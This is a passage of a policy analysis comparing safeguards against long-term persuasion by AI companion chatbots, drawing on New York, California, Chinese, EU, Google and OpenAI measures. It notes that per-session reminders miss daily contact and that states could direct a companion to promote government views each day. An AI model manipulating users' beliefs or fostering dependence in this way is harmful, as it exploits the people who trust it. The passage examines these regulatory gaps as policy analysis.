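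Both states include sustained contact in their definitions of a companion. New York's definition includes remembering earlier sessions, and California's includes keeping up a relationship across several interactions. But the timed reminders apply to a single sitting, so someone who talked to a companion for 93 minutes every day would spend 566 hours a year with it without reaching a two-hour or three-hour limit. The notices would also have helped Brooks little, because he already knew that ChatGPT was a machine.

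| Safeguard | Part of the argument it addresses | Does it cover contact over weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's manipulation threshold | Ability to change beliefs, when someone misuses it | Yes in its wording, but the published test uses one intervention |
| OpenAI's usage rules | Direction by political campaigns and influence operations | Investigations could, but there is no persuasion threshold |
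| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Direction by anyone who supplies or uses the system | Yes, if significant harm is likely, but it requires no test |
| China's rules | Hours of use, dependence and ease of leaving | Dependence can, but the draft's two-hour reminder covers one sitting |
| New York's law | Whether users know they are talking to AI | No: notices apply to one conversation |
| California's law | Disclosure, and long sessions for minors | No: break reminders apply to one sitting |

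States are the hardest persuaders to restrain with these measures. The EU Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. China's rules protect users from becoming too dependent on a company's chatbot, but its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese companion chatbot could therefore remind its user to take a break, make it easy to leave and still promote the government's views every day.
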